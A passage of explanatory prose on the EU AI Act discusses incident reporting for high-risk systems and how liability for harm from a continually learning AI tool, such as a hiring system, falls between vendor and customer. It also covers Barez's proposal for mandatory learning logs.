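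Barez asks whether the harm in an incident came from the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two. A provider doesn't need to know this to recognise a *serious incident*, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to consequences such as death or serious damage to health. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report these incidents for high-risk systems starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the related requirements.

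Barez's worry is justified, however, for deciding who should have prevented the harm. When a hiring tool rejects applicants unlawfully after a year of learning, the vendor may be responsible if the learning stayed within its plan, or the customer may be if it fed the tool data that the plan excluded. To determine which, an investigator would need the copy's state at the time of the decision and a record of what it had learned from. Barez proposes making such logs mandatory. The rules on planned learning and substantial modification don't apply to the lawyer's drafting assistant, because it isn't high-risk, so such a record would exist only if its supplier chose to keep one or some other law required it.
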